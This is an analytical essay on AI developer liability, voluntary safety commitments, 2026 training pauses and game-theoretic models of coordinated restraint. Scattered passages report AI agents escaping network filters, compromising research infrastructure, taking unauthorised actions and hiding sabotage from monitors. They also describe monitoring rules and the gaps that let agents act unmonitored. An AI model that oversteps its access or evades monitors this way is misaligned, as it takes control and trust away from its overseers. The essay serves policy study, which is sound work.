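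A liability shield for developers whose agents are certified would encourage them to submit to outside tests, which is a real benefit. But caution seems right where the doubt is about alignment, because some misaligned agents will pass and their developers would no longer have to pay for the harm those agents do. If the tests are poor, the shield would remove the developers' main financial reason to look for problems the tests missed.

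### Shareholders as claimants

If a developer lists on the stock market, investors can also sue it. Under American securities law, people who buy newly issued shares can recover losses if the prospectus misstated or omitted something important, even if the company acted in good faith. If a developer told investors that its tests were securely isolated, and its agents then escaped, the claim would depend on the fall in the share price, so the incident could be expensive even if it injured nobody.

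Shareholders can also sue directors for ignoring safety, whether or not the company is listed. Boeing's directors settled such a suit over the 737 MAX in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Directors who fear a similar suit have a reason to ask for regular reports on misaligned agents, and such a report would have helped OpenAI's leaders in May 2026. Securities law, however, mostly punishes companies for misleading investors, so a developer that warns in its prospectus that its agents may escape can still deploy them.

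### Whether liability has held anything back

It is difficult to tell whether liability has kept a particular agent out of use, because a company's lawyers are unlikely to let it say so. OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour in tests. The decision became public the day before LASST sued, so that suit can't have prompted it, although OpenAI already faced many others. According to the *National Law Review* article on the agent suits, OpenAI cited the decision as part of its response to LASST, saying that it had held back a model that didn't meet its safety standards.

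Lawsuits have had a clearer effect on chatbots. Thubron reports that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s as a result of the Raines' suit. In November 2025, while Garcia's case was pending, Character.AI went further and barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. It said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators, so the lawsuits may have been only part of the reason. Both companies could identify the users and conversations that had led to the claims, and kept offering their products to everyone else.

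## Developers' voluntary commitments and how they have held

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without an order from any court or regulator. Frontier developers have promised since 2023 to hold back dangerous models voluntarily. Such a promise adds to a company's good intentions only if the company would keep it even when doing so became expensive.

A bank loan is an example of a binding promise. Under a typical contract, the bank can demand its money back if the borrower's debts exceed a stated multiple of its earnings. The trigger and the resulting action are both clear, auditors check the figures, a court can make the borrower pay, and the borrower can't change the terms alone. The table rates the developers' main promises on these five points.

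| Promise | Clear trigger | Named action | Outside judge | Cost of breach | Safe from amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Partly: a more powerful model's release | Testing, security and disclosure, with no duty to withhold a model | None | Reputation | No |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company sets its own | Not developing or deploying the model | None | Reputation | No |
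| Companies' safety frameworks | Often | Safeguards, seldom a pause | California's attorney general, where SB 53 applies | Reputation, and fines under SB 53 | No |
| White House Accord, 2026 | None reported | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | The auditor | Reputation | No |

### What companies promised and what they did

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the Biden administration, and nine more joined later. They promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test new models before release, to protect unreleased models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) and to publish reports on what their models could do. A company could keep all eight promises and still release a model that had done badly in its tests.

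Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. This method measures disclosure, so a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it also scores zero. But without disclosure, outsiders can't check whether a company is keeping its commitments or hold it to them.

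The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were stronger on paper. Sixteen companies, later joined by a few others, agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. They also agreed to publish frameworks explaining this by February 2025. Some were late; xAI had only a draft by then and published its full framework in August. Twelve companies had adopted frameworks by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund).

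*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) assessed all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. It found that hardly any company had made the central promise, which is to pause development at a specified level of capability. The study grades the quality of the promises, so a company that kept all of its promises could still score badly.

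Some developers' compliance has also been disputed. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published safety information about it only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the promises it made in Seoul, which Google denied. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had then secured to aligning superintelligent AI, but *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team doing this work never received anything close to that.

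Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is legally unenforceable, so an auditor who found a company's controls inadequate would have no power under it to stop the company from deploying a model.

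SB 53 gives some promises legal force, because California can fine large developers that don't follow their own published frameworks. But a developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can also choose which promises to put in the legally binding document. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties. Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real".

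Elsewhere, developers' commitments depend mainly on reputation. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that people underestimate how strong its influence is. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this approach but worries that some recruits mention a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Recruits can also reward only what they can observe, which is a small part of how a company trains and tests its models.

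### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of the safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy tied a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, to each stage of capability. If a model was about to reach the next stage and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause until they were. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text as saying that the system "implicitly requires" such a pause. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

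Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish.

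Anthropic had also hoped that governments would be acting by the time its models became this capable, but the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve. For example, Anthropic would probably need help from national security agencies to protect model weights against the most capable state hackers. It considered defining those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

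The ambiguity can't explain the change by itself. Anthropic had already dealt with uncertain test results by applying the stricter safeguards anyway, and it found those manageable, but the next set would have been much more burdensome. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also changed the policy because the old one gave it an incentive not to admit that it had reached a threshold, since the admission could force it to pause.

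Competition mattered too. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In Carlsmith's chimpanzee analogy, those who refuse to use the animals likewise fall behind.

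Version 3.0 sorts the old commitments into two groups. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do. The more demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will try to promote but doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic also raised its threshold for automated research from a model that could replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Reaching the earlier threshold would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that the risks were acceptable. Under version 3.0, making that case is recommended rather than required.

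In exchange, Anthropic promised more information. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. These reports explain why the company decided to go ahead and cover some models used only internally. An outside expert must review a report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a significant part of the text. Otherwise, Anthropic sets the goals and assesses its own progress.

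Critics regard the change as a broken promise. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic was always free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to the policy. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said the policy was binding. That is one person's memory, but Karnofsky's concession makes it easier to believe.

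Mowshowitz thinks the account of a company giving in to competitive pressure is oversimplified but not wrong. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he reports that some observers now consider every developer's safety commitments worthless.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version of Anthropic's policy but came round to it. They think Anthropic could have kept its pledge to pause and fallen behind, kept it and used an exception to get out of it, or dropped it openly, and they prefer the last option. They also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy. Even so, they expect the change to make deployment of a model with unacceptable risks more likely, because Anthropic will cause less alarm by admitting to unacceptable risk in a report than it would have by pausing.

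That argument is reasonable about honesty, but it implies that informed observers didn't expect Anthropic to keep the clearest pledge in the industry. If so, other developers' vaguer pledges deserve little weight as restraints on deployment. Anthropic has also kept changing its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the fourth amendment in less than five months.

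### Exceptions for careless rivals

Williams and Freund trace the exception in Anthropic's policy through its successive versions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written similar ones into theirs.

| Policy | What a rival has to do | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Scale up so recklessly that it threatens imminent catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" |
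| Anthropic, from October 2024 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while urging the US government to act |
| Anthropic, from February 2026 | Not adopt the stronger safeguards | Go without them too, unless it has a clear lead |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements, after checking that the risk has changed and announcing the adjustment |
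| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Not adopt similar protections | Decline to adopt some of its own |

OpenAI's exception is fairly narrow. It applies only if a rival has released a dangerous system and OpenAI judges that its own adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's 2024 exception, by contrast, could apply based on a forecast about a rival. Anthropic has since changed its default from strong safeguards that it might relax to weaker ones that it might strengthen.

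These exceptions address a real problem, because a developer that holds back alone may achieve nothing if an equally dangerous agent comes out anyway. But if two developers are both about to pass a threshold and neither has the safeguards ready, a rule like Anthropic's from 2024 would let each cite the other as its reason to go ahead, even though each would have waited if the other had. Each would also be judging a competitor's private safeguards from outside, with a strong interest in finding them inadequate.

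Anthropic never publicly relied on its exception before removing the pledge. It has since added a commitment in the opposite direction, to make a significant effort to match a rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable. This should help effective, affordable safeguards spread, but it won't help much with a safeguard that no developer can afford to adopt first.

### When developers did hold back

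In 2026 the two leading companies repeatedly stopped work that they could legally have continued.

| When | Developer | What it held back | Stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Internal access to a model for long tasks | Failures that its tests had missed | OpenAI used the failures to build new tests |
| Summer | OpenAI | Some training of models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Resumed after two weeks |
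| Summer | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Unauthorised actions by its agents | Resumed after several weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent's escape onto the internet | Resumed on 1 October |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope | Shelved |
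| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Security and alignment | Postponed to January or later |

Internal use, rather than the tests that were supposed to precede it, led to OpenAI's first pause of the summer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure in a model trained to keep working on a problem for a long time, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its own agents to the Hugging Face attack, the company also shut down a service it used for training after agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

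The pause that OpenAI announced on 18 August lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller runs to see how the model behaved.

OpenAI admitted that the work brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. Under the new system, staff who received an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary had 30 minutes to confirm that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they were expected to stop the activity.

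On 20 September that system was used in a real escape. An agent in a training run was looking for information about a blogger. It wasn't supposed to have internet access, but it found a gap in the network filters and used it to question an outside chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and nobody stopped it until two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, OpenAI missed its own deadline by about two hours.

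Although the harm was close to nil, OpenAI ended that run for good and paused all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defences further. The company said its training had already correctly penalised what the agent did, which is troubling for anyone who hopes to train such behaviour away.

OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, when it restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before the restart, teams of agents tested the repairs by trying to break out of their restricted environments. They found unknown software flaws and escape routes to the internet, which OpenAI then fixed. The public did not learn of the restart until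 23 October.

Outsiders had not confirmed that the defences were sound. The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported several further vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

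GPT-6.1 Astra is the only finished model in the table whose developer cancelled its public release because of doubts about alignment. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the decision to the model's failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope. The failure appeared in tests and had not yet harmed any customer. The decision may have cost OpenAI less than it appears, because the company still had a leading product in GPT-6 Astra, which had gone on sale a few weeks earlier. The report concerned public release and leaves open whether staff could use the model internally.

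### Anthropic's pauses and its 14-day wait

Anthropic's summer pause in training followed two incidents that it disclosed in late July. In one, its model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's own *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower pause, limited to the riskier training environments, and a halt to outside tests of hacking ability. Anthropic had removed its pledge to pause about five months before the incidents became public.

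Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports his statement that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Amodei said he would postpone the work further if necessary, and he called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

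Anthropic is using at least part of the pause for safety work, which makes it more useful than a pause spent serving customers. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others were following. The company had also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. However, smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei has acknowledged that this will recover some of the lost time (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026).

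The most detailed criticism comes from techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The company released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, so its customers lost nothing. On 26 October, it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its filing for a stock market listing.

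The article concedes that this filing also counts in Anthropic's favour. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so the company probably did delay something. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of Amodei's essay, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. If investors don't punish a six-week delay, developers have less excuse for refusing one, but those that agree to one also give up less than Amodei suggests.

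An earlier delay may have set Anthropic back more. The same article cites a post in which Amodei said the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months. That four-month delay was longer than any of the training pauses, though he did not publish this account until October.

Amodei also announced a standing rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. This restraint is welcome because such research is internal deployment, which most laws barely touch. The company may use the model for safety, alignment and security work during the wait. Amodei calls the rule experimental and says the wait may be lengthened. It is currently less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants Congress to impose on everyone.

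Judged on the five points from the loan contract, the 14-day rule does well on its trigger and action. The trigger is the end of training, so it doesn't depend on a disputed capability test. But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which work counts as safety research. Some techniques, such as those that make a model follow instructions more reliably, can make the model both safer and more capable.

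Evaluators working inside the company, as in Amodei's outline for legislation, could check such decisions. Anthropic promised in September to admit them, OpenAI matched the promise, and Amodei says the work has begun. Mowshowitz called it an excellent commitment but thinks neither company has fully kept it, because both restrict access to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who can't see how a new training method works can still check dates, which would be enough to show whether a company waited 14 days.

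### How far the pauses bind

Developers sometimes hold back without being forced to, as two did in 2026. OpenAI stopped most of its frontier research because an agent had questioned a chatbot, and it gave up a release that would have earned money. Anthropic delayed its next model although no new accident had occurred. Carlsmith was right to expect that the head of an AI company would take alarming signs seriously.

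Written commitments explain little of this behaviour. OpenAI's framework called for stricter safeguards during development once the company couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, which delayed some of the work. But the September pause was a response to a failed safety case, and Anthropic paused when it no longer had a pledge to do so. The companies acted because they were alarmed, or because they feared what courts, customers and governments would do. If that alarm fades, very little in their policies would oblige them to pause again.

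The length of the pauses also depended on what the companies set out to fix. OpenAI could find and close holes in its network in eleven days. Determining whether a capable agent has acceptable objectives is a different kind of problem, and in Gan's scenario the necessary safety research takes about 17 months, roughly twelve times as long as Anthropic's planned delay. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't name a finding that would convince him, and Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would recognize that this was the case.

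In the most favourable case, GPT-6.1 Astra, the agent failed its tests. OpenAI faced a harder decision with GPT-6 Astra, which it released. That model had done well on several alignment tests but could sometimes hide sabotage from OpenAI's monitors when told to.

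## Agreements among developers to hold back together

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their training in 2026, but each decided alone. In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI said it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. An agreement could remove that uncertainty through a joint hold, in which each developer holds back on the understanding that the others will too.

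A developer that holds back alone loses business to its rivals, and one of them may deploy a comparable agent anyway. If every developer able to build such an agent holds back, none falls behind and the agent stays out of use. But each developer's decision then depends on what it believes about the others as well as about its own agent.

### When holding back together pays

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each finished an agent of doubtful alignment. If only one releases its agent, it takes $3 billion of business from the other. If both release, neither gains. If the agents are misaligned, any release costs each developer everything it owns, $200 billion. Assume also that the agents are either both aligned or both misaligned, because nobody has solved the alignment problem, so a second release adds no danger.

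If both developers put the chance of misalignment at 0.5%, any release costs each of them an expected $1 billion. The table shows the results in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| A releases | 2, −4 | −1, −1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by releasing, whether B holds back (2 rather than 0) or releases (−1 rather than −4). The same is true for B, so both release, and each ends up $1 billion worse off than if both had held back.

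If they put the chance at 2% instead, any release costs each of them an expected $4 billion.

| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 0, 0 | −7, −1 |
| A releases | −1, −7 | −4, −4 |

This is an assurance game. Releasing alone now loses A $1 billion, so A prefers to hold as long as B does. If B releases, A still does better by releasing too. The outcome is stable if both hold or if both release. A should hold only if it is more than 75% confident that B will.

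Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the general rule. If *q* is the probability A gives to B holding, A should hold if

*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b* > *q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *d*

Here *a* is A's payoff if both hold back, *b* if only A holds back, *c* if only A releases and *d* if both release. By cooperation they mean keeping up an acceptable standard of safety while still competing, but the rule applies equally to holding back an agent.

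The two tables differ only in how dangerous the developers think the agents are. The dilemma becomes an assurance game when they put the risk of catastrophe at 1.5%, where the expected loss equals the $3 billion gain. Both developers have to think the risk is that high, though. If A puts it at 2% and B at 0.5%, B will release, and so will A if it knows what B thinks. Even if both see the danger, each also has to trust the other to hold back. If A expects B to release, A faces the risk of catastrophe whatever it does, as in Tan's model, so only the $3 billion affects its choice.

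Verification raises *q* and makes cheating less profitable. Suppose A would discover B's preparations early enough to limit B's gain to $0.5 billion. B would then lose $0.5 billion by releasing alone, even at a 0.5% chance of misalignment, so developers that see little danger would also be in an assurance game. A penalty of $2.5 billion for releasing would have the same effect. A penalty above $3 billion would make trust unnecessary, because A would do better by holding even if B released. Somebody outside the agreement would probably have to collect such a penalty.

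Having few parties also helps, because one release is enough to end the agreement. If A is 90% confident that each rival will hold back, independently of the others, and needs to be 75% confident that they all will, it can join an agreement with two rivals (81%) but not with three (73%).

Askell and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumptions that being first is at least moderately valuable and that companies care only about profit and play the game once. They don't believe that companies care only about profit, and they note that latecomers sometimes do better because they can build on the leader's research and face clearer rules.

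Cooperation is also easier when developers play repeatedly. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer that cheats gains $2 billion once, then loses $1 billion in every later round because its rival no longer cooperates. The threat of retaliation is therefore enough to deter cheating if there is always more than a two-thirds chance of another round. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the game more like a single round. A developer that expects its next model to settle the race has little reason to care whether its rivals trust it afterwards.

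### A race with several teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that choose how careful to be rather than whether to release. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works as intended equals the winning team's safety level, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster.

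Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If none of the *n* teams knows anybody's capability, including its own, each chooses the safety level

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. The table applies the paper's formulas with *μ* set at 2, so that the largest possible difference in skill counts for twice as much as abandoning every precaution.

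| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues argue that a race among five teams is much more dangerous than a race between two, and that reducing enmity between teams never increases the danger. They therefore suggest merging projects and building trust. In 2018, OpenAI promised something close to a merger. It said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did.

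Surprisingly, openness about capability raises the risk in this example, because a team that can see a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead. A later model, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, finds that openness can raise or lower the risk, because rivals may instead discover that they are far apart and compete less. Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that openness would make their race riskier.

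All these risk figures depend on the strong assumptions that the first team to finish wins everything, that taking risks always makes a team faster, and that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. If coming second were nearly as good as winning, teams would have much less reason to take risks. If teams underestimate their own risks, as Soares expects, the danger would be greater than the model implies.

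### The calls to slow down in 2026

According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic pledged in June 2026 to slow down only if every rival did the same. The site called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. That may be right, but a developer in an assurance game, where each developer prefers to slow down if the others do, would also make a conditional pledge.

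On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack, staff at the leading developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, and Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported the higher total a day later. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research across the whole frontier, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

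OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count of 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, together about 4% of the three workforces. He found only xAI, Elon Musk's company, conspicuously missing. The letter was useful evidence that people at rival companies believed in the same danger, but 4% of employees, even senior ones, can't commit their employers.

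*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

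He also thought that American companies could not slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that his November essay put that lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. By his reasoning, an American agreement could safely slow them down by a year at most, while the safety research in Gan's scenario takes 17 months.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, lists the replies to the essay. About an hour after it appeared, Musk posted "Dario is right". Ninety minutes later, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. That evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would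 know the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture.

Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety, and that pacing would slow progress but it would still be rapid. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful companies in one country would be setting the rules for everyone.

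Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with the other chief executives. On 15 September, as ETV Bharat reported, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. In effect, he was arguing that it was enough for each company to hold back its own models separately.

The discussion became more specific in November. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* dates Pachocki's call for shared measures of progress to 22 November. On 30 November, Amodei published his second essay and OpenAI followed within hours. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he still wanted it to slow. OpenAI wanted common standards so that developers wouldn't suffer for being careful. InfoCom notes that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce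 its proposed limits, and NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling them "a high-level idea".

The same day, the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had replaced Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August. *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (Mint, 2026) reports that he credited recursive self-improvement with speeding up Google's development of new models. He said human oversight would remain essential. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he also called being at the frontier "priority zero". Neither article mentions any offer to slow down.

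The table separates what each company said from what it promised and did. All five also signed the White House Accord.

| Company | Words | Specific undertakings on pace | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed pacing the frontier | Embedded evaluators; a 14-day wait before a new model helps to build its successors | Launched models on 22 September and 9 November, postponed pretraining its next one, then paused general release of new frontier models |
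| OpenAI | Agreed, and later proposed shared limits | Embedded evaluators | Paused training for 11 days, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December |
| Google | Hassabis endorsed the direction | None reported | Released four Gemini 4 models |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Musk endorsed the essay | None reported | No pause reported |
| Meta | Zuckerberg doubted the need for an industry-wide slowdown | None reported | No further pause reported |

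Mint confirms the four Gemini releases, named Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, but says only that they came in recent months. Freedom Bunker, a weaker source that republishes other sites' articles, dates them all after mid-October and Neon to 18 November. Google had not promised to hold back, but after these releases a rival deciding whether to hold back would reasonably have been less confident that Google would do the same.

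Anthropic's own research was speeding up too. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic let METR assess its models and safety practices in October, and that METR found in November that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Amodei may still have been sincere, since a company can want everyone to slow down and still move as fast as it can until they do. A developer in either game should do the same if it expects the others to release.

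The specific steps are also small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between runaway self-improvement and the most dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks. Six 90-day waits would add about 18 months if every developer observed them and didn't continue work on capabilities with older models in the meantime.

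### Checking that the others are holding

Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if others at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". Verifying that developers are holding back together means checking their training runs, internal use and release dates.

| What the parties must verify | What outsiders can see | What an embedded evaluator could add | What might still escape |
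|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Little beyond the company's statements | Schedules and records of what the company's computers are doing | Runs on undisclosed computers, or stages of training the agreement doesn't count |
| Internal use | Almost nothing | Records of which models staff use, and for what | Capability research that the company describes as safety research |
| Release dates | The date of any public release | Early access for selected customers | Major upgrades that the company presents as minor ones |

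A joint hold is in one respect easier to verify than a company's own delay. Outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's six-week postponement partly because they had never seen the original date. If an agreement said that nobody would start a certain kind of training before 1 March, its parties would only need to know whether anybody had started, not what each company would have done otherwise.

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment about pace, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Huamani and Chan describe evaluators with offices, access badges and company laptops. These evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and the finished models. An evaluator with this access might have noticed the message board that OpenAI's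 agents were using in May.

The access so far falls short of this, because the companies protect their trade secrets. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Huamani and Chan, also points out that the arrangement remains voluntary and under the companies' control until they make their commitments firm and public. A company could presumably revoke an evaluator's access just when there was a problem to find. Evaluators also have no special way to discover whether an agent is hiding its objectives, so they can confirm that a developer is holding an agent back much more easily than they can say when it would be safe to stop holding it back.

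An evaluator inside one company also can't report on the others. A joint hold would need evaluators at every company, with permission to tell all the parties when one of them broke the agreement. Amodei's list of duties doesn't include such reports. The evaluators should probably report as little else as possible. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous, so stating only that each company is still holding back would be safer than comparing their unreleased models.

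OpenAI published its perplexity scores to help developers agree on limits, but if other developers do the same and find themselves nearly level, they may race harder. The scores also can't serve as verification yet because, as InfoCom points out, they come from OpenAI's internal code and outsiders can't check them.

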